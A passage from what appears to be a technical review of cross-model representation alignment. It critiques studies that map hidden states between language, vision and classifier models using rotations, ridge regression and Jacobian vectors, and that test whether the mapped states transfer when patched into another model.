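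The more flexible maps had smaller errors but found fewer translations. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these maps reduce the squared error by distorting angles, which a rotation preserves. The search for the nearest state used angles, so the rotation had an advantage.

Retrieval was even better in the middle layers, reaching 98.1% for English and French at layer 8. But the clouds matched only loosely. For English paired with French, Russian, Chinese or Arabic, the error left after rotation at that layer was 0.79 to 0.93 times as large as the target states. If the clouds are centred and equal in size, this means that the Procrustes similarity s is between 0.57 and 0.69, and that a rotation with the best change of scale accounts for only 32% to 47% of the variance.

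Retrieval can still succeed because a translation only has to be closer than the other candidates. At s = 0.6, the cosine between a rotated sentence and its translation is typically about 0.6. In a cloud with around 50 effective dimensions, cosines between unrelated sentences have a standard deviation of about 0.14, so even the highest of 5,000 would usually be about 0.5. High retrieval accuracy is therefore good evidence that the two models share structure, but weak evidence that the distances between sentences are the same in both.

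Zhou and colleagues consider the remaining error mostly harmless because 88% to 93% of it lies outside the target's ten largest directions. But an error spread evenly over all 768 directions would have 98.7% outside those ten, so the actual error falls disproportionately in the important directions. The results of inserting the rotated states into another model are a better reason for optimism.

### Patching a capital city

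The patching test used 30 countries and their capitals. For example, while the German model reads a German prompt about the capital of Spain, the researchers replace its hidden state at the country's name with the English model's rotated state for France, at every layer from a chosen one to the last. The patch counts as a success if it raises the probability of the German word for Paris. There are 870 such combinations of countries for each language.

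Success rates were 66% to 85% across French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. When each model received its own state for the other country, the rates were 76% to 98%. Random states with the same average and spread succeeded about half the time, as expected, while unrotated English states did worse than chance.

In the German model, the rotated English states succeeded 85% of the time and the model's own states 98%. Chance is 50%, so the rotated states achieved about 73% of the gain over chance that the model's own states did. The rotation was fitted on averages over whole sentences of other text, so applying it to single words in the middle of a prompt is a demanding test of whether it generalises. The same rotations also beat the random states on six other kinds of fact between English and German, though three of the seven sets of facts were too small to be conclusive.

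But Zhou and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the patch as flipping the model's prediction. They count a rise in the probability of Paris from 1% to 2% as a success, even if Madrid remains far more likely. They had seen a similar problem with the unrestricted linear map, which they left out of the main results because it raised the probability of both capitals, often favouring the original one. They also chose the starting layer separately for each language to show the rotation at its best. Reporting how often the inserted capital became the most probable answer would show how strong the effect is.

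### Maps that fail on another subject

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) got a much less favourable result in *Thinking in Different Spaces*. They fitted maps from each of five "teacher" models to each of four smaller "student" models, 20 pairs in all. They used TruthfulQA, which asks factual questions that often invite common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They scaled every hidden state to length 1 and fitted the maps by ridge regression, which finds a linear map while penalising large weights.

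To compare subjects, Armstrong and colleagues fitted each map on 200 factual or 200 mathematics questions and tested it on 100 of each kind. On new questions of the same kind, the average R² was 0.343 for factual questions and 0.256 for mathematics. The average was −3.83 when they applied the factual maps to mathematics and −1.73 when they applied the mathematics maps to factual questions. All 20 pairs failed in both directions. They conclude that the two kinds of reasoning occupy perpendicular subspaces.

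That explanation does not account for the R² of −3.83. If mathematics problems varied only in directions that factual questions never used, ridge regression would have given those directions no weight, and the factual map would make the same prediction for every mathematics problem. R² would then be zero if that prediction were centred correctly, so a value of −3.83 requires a further error.

A difference in average hidden state between the two subjects could cause such an error. Suppose the map always predicts the student's average state for factual questions. Its R² on mathematics, computed over all units together, would be −3.83 if the student's average states for the two subjects were 1.96 times as far apart as the state for a typical mathematics problem is from the mathematics average. The maps could fail this badly even if the hidden states varied in the same directions for both subjects.

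The results for individual pairs fit this account well. The table gives the range of R² across the five teachers for each student.

| Student | Factual map on mathematics | Mathematics map on factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | −8.17 to −7.87 | −3.23 to −2.91 |
| Gemma-2B | −3.06 to −2.51 | −1.31 to −1.12 |
| Llama-1B | −2.85 to −2.39 | −1.19 to −1.08 |
| Phi-3-Mini | −1.93 to −1.81 | −1.67 to −1.49 |

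The score depends strongly on the student and hardly at all on the teacher. A shift in the student's average would produce about the same score with every teacher, while a mismatch between two models' subspaces should vary with both models. Testing the maps after subtracting each subject's average would show how much of the failure remains.

The maps were also fitted to too little data. Activations for 200 questions can vary around their average in at most 199 directions, but the students have more than 1,500 units and the largest teacher has 8,192. The questions give no information about how the two models correspond in the remaining directions. Activations for text on a new subject will often vary in some of those directions, and the map will miss that variation even if a single linear relationship holds for every kind of text.

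*Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation* (2018) had earlier fitted separate maps to different neighbourhoods of word vectors, such as the words nearest to "multivitamins". The further apart two neighbourhoods were, the more their maps differed, and the paper concluded that no single linear map was adequate. This result may have a similar cause, because a map fitted to a narrow group of words is poorly determined in directions where those words barely vary.

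Armstrong and colleagues also report that a rotation did worse than chance. Its average R² was −0.557 on factual questions and −1.290 on mathematics, while a regression fitted on shuffled pairs scored −0.274 and −0.218. This comparison is biased against the rotation, because a regression that finds no relationship can shrink its predictions towards the average and score close to zero, while a rotation can't shrink anything. For centred clouds of equal spread, the rotation-only formula gives −1 when there is no match. The factual score is therefore better than that baseline. The mathematics score is too low to be explained by a missing match alone, which suggests a shift or a difference in spread. A rotation fitted on shuffled pairs would have been the right control.

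Scarce data also hurts a rotation more than it hurts ridge regression. Ridge regression gives no weight to directions that the fitting questions didn't cover, but a full rotation must map them somewhere, so it maps them arbitrarily. Zhou and colleagues had around 4,000 sentences for 768 units, which probably accounts for much of the difference between the two studies.

A map fitted on both subjects together would be more informative. If it did as well on each subject as a map fitted on that subject alone, the earlier failure would have come from poor coverage in the fitting data. The joint map could also do this well if the two subjects occupied perpendicular subspaces, because a linear map can treat perpendicular directions independently. If it did clearly worse on both subjects despite plenty of examples, the correspondence between the models would differ between subjects. We could fit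 a map on many subjects except mathematics and test it on mathematics to distinguish a single general relationship from two unrelated ones.

*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, by the same first author, provides some evidence for the coverage explanation. The sentiment direction in that paper transferred fully once the data used to fit the map included reviews.

### Directions that change the output

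Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared hidden states by their effect on a model's output instead of by their arrangement. For each word, they calculated the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, either immediately or later in the text. They calculated this from the model's Jacobian, averaged over many passages. The Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each hidden number changes slightly. This gives each word a vector at each layer, and the angles between these vectors can be compared across models.

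Among 23 language models from five families, the average debiased CKA between these sets of vectors reached 0.78 in late layers for pairs of models from different families. Part of this similarity comes from the network's last step, which converts hidden states into words. The vectors used in that step had a CKA of 0.64 on their own. When Murphy and Brostow kept those vectors but replaced the earlier layers with untrained ones, the CKA was 0.57. The trained layers therefore account for only part of the match.

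They then fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others, in each of 56 directed pairs of models from different families. They tested whether a rotated vector from another model had the same side effects as the model's own vector. For example, pushing a model towards "dog" should raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of an unrelated word. Over about 2,500 other words, the two sets of side effects had a correlation of 0.78 halfway through the network and 0.72 in late layers. The best linear map reached 0.85 and 0.78, so the rotation's correlations were about 92% as high. Rotations fitted on shuffled words did not reproduce the side effects.

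The rotations also worked between language and vision. Murphy and Brostow took a vector pointing from one object to another in a text model. They added it to the representations of image patches in one half of a picture in Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images. In 92% of tests, Qwen3-VL reported the new object only in that half. However, it had been trained on pictures with text, so it had already learned to connect the two.

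Image classifiers trained without any text offer a cleaner test. Rotated vectors from language models raised the score of the intended class in all 437 combinations. The average increase was 3.10 units on a logarithmic scale, which multiplies the odds by about 22, but this was only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own vectors. Scores for closely related classes also rose, by about two thirds as much, so much of what transferred was the general category.

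A rotation may do well partly because of how transformers use their hidden states. Most transformers divide each hidden state by its length before a layer uses it, so a later layer can no longer undo a stretch along one axis. For example, stretching the first axis by 3 leaves the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) unchanged after division by length, but changes the result for (1, 1) from (0.71, 0.71) to (0.95, 0.32). Any matrix that keeps the first two states as they are must leave every vector unchanged, so no matrix can restore all three.

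Normalisation, an architectural feature, gives each model's angles a definite meaning, but it doesn't make two models' angles equal. Murphy and Brostow leave open why the angles agree across models, and suggest that the models may have learned the same relations among concepts. When they replaced normalisation in a small vision transformer, the rotation did no worse relative to the best linear map, so normalisation isn't the whole explanation.

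The training objective seems to matter too. Vision models trained without labels showed no agreement of this kind with language models. Their neighbour overlap was 0.140, below the 0.174 found with untrained layers, although their ordinary hidden states did match. These networks have no trained output for words or classes, and so no natural vector for "dog", which may be enough to explain the difference.

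### Does high similarity predict transfer?

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that high kernel alignment, the quantity on which CKA is based, limits the error of a stitched model. But a limit on average error for one task doesn't guarantee that a model can use a state produced by a map fitted on other text.

Zhang and Xin (2026) show how large the difference can be in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*. They mapped hidden states from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, two transformers from the same family with the same tokenizer. The average cosine between predicted and actual states was 0.97, with an R² of 0.88. They then inserted the mapped states two thirds of the way through the larger model while it answered multi-step reasoning questions.

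| State inserted into the larger model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 8.8% |
| Its own state, put back unchanged | 8.8% |
| A small amount of the mapped state, added | 9.3% |
| Mapped state as a replacement | 0.3% |
| The same, rescaled to the usual length | 0.8% |
| Mapped state from a different question | 0.5–0.6% |

Putting back the model's own state changed nothing, so the insertion works properly. The mapped states were about 80 times too short, but correcting their length barely helped. A cosine of 0.97 still leaves an error almost a quarter as long as the state, which was evidently enough to disrupt the later layers. Adding a small amount of the mapped state didn't improve results either, but this is weaker evidence because the smaller model was the sender. Its written notes didn't help the receiver either, so its states may have contained nothing useful.

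*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* reports a case where similar fits led to different results. It fitted small neural networks between models, then looked for the matching state among 20 test questions. For three pairs of models that read from left to right, the match was right 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. For FLAN-T5's encoder, which reads in both directions, it was right 5% of the time.

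The next test inserted a question's mapped state into a model with an otherwise empty prompt and checked whether the model's output resembled that question more than the other 19. From Qwen2 to Phi-3, this succeeded in 7 of 30 trials, compared with none when the inserted state came from a different question. Neither pair with Mistral as the receiver had any successes, even though their maps fitted just as well. The successful outputs were usually related to the question but didn't answer it. One question about the square of 9 led to a calculation of a triangle's area.

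The paper attributes the difference to architecture, but Phi-3 and Mistral are both transformers that process text from left to right. They also differ in size, depth and instruction tuning. The 30 trials used only ten questions, three times each, and the positive result was barely significant (p = 0.047 after correction). The experiment does show that equally good retrieval need not lead to equally good transfer.

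CKA was a poor guide in that study. Between Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, it was 0.81 to 0.82 in the middle layers of untrained models but only about 0.01 in trained ones, even though untrained models have learned nothing worth transferring. Neighbour overlap gave a more sensible order, rising from 0.05 to 0.06 before training to 0.18 to 0.30 after it.

Armstrong and colleagues also inserted the teacher's mapped states into the student, using questions that the teacher had answered correctly and the student had not. At the best layer and strength for each pair, this corrected an average of 25% of the student's errors on both subjects. The quality of the map was almost uncorrelated with the number of corrections (−0.07), but the best R² for every pair was between 0.62 and 0.68, which is too narrow a range to reveal much of a relationship. Choosing the best of 128 settings per pair also favours lucky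 corrections, and any disturbance to the student's states will change some wrong answers. Inserting the teacher's state for a different question would show how many corrections depended on the right content.

Information that two models share may have little effect on what they do. *Convergence Without Understanding* trained a simple classifier on one model's hidden states to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then used it to predict another model's success. The classifier's predictions for the other model were right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always choosing the more common outcome. Some of that advantage could come from recognising which of the four tests a question belonged to. Removing the relevant directions changed only 1.5% of the models' answers, or 5.5% in a larger test on easier questions. A sign that a question is easy need not help a model choose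 its answer, so this result is less surprising than the paper suggests.

On present evidence, high similarity makes a usable map more likely but doesn't predict whether a particular transfer will work. Adding a direction to a model's own state has worked more reliably than replacing the whole state, presumably because the rest of the state stays intact. Maps also work better when the fitting data cover the kind of text the maps will be used on. To measure how closely similarity is related to successful transfer, researchers would need pairs of models with a wide range of debiased CKA scores and enough varied text to determine each map. They could then compare the effect of inserting each mapped state with the effects of inserting the receiver's own state and a state from the wrong input. The language models in these patching studies are all transformers, so including state-space models would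 also show whether transfer is harder between different architectures.
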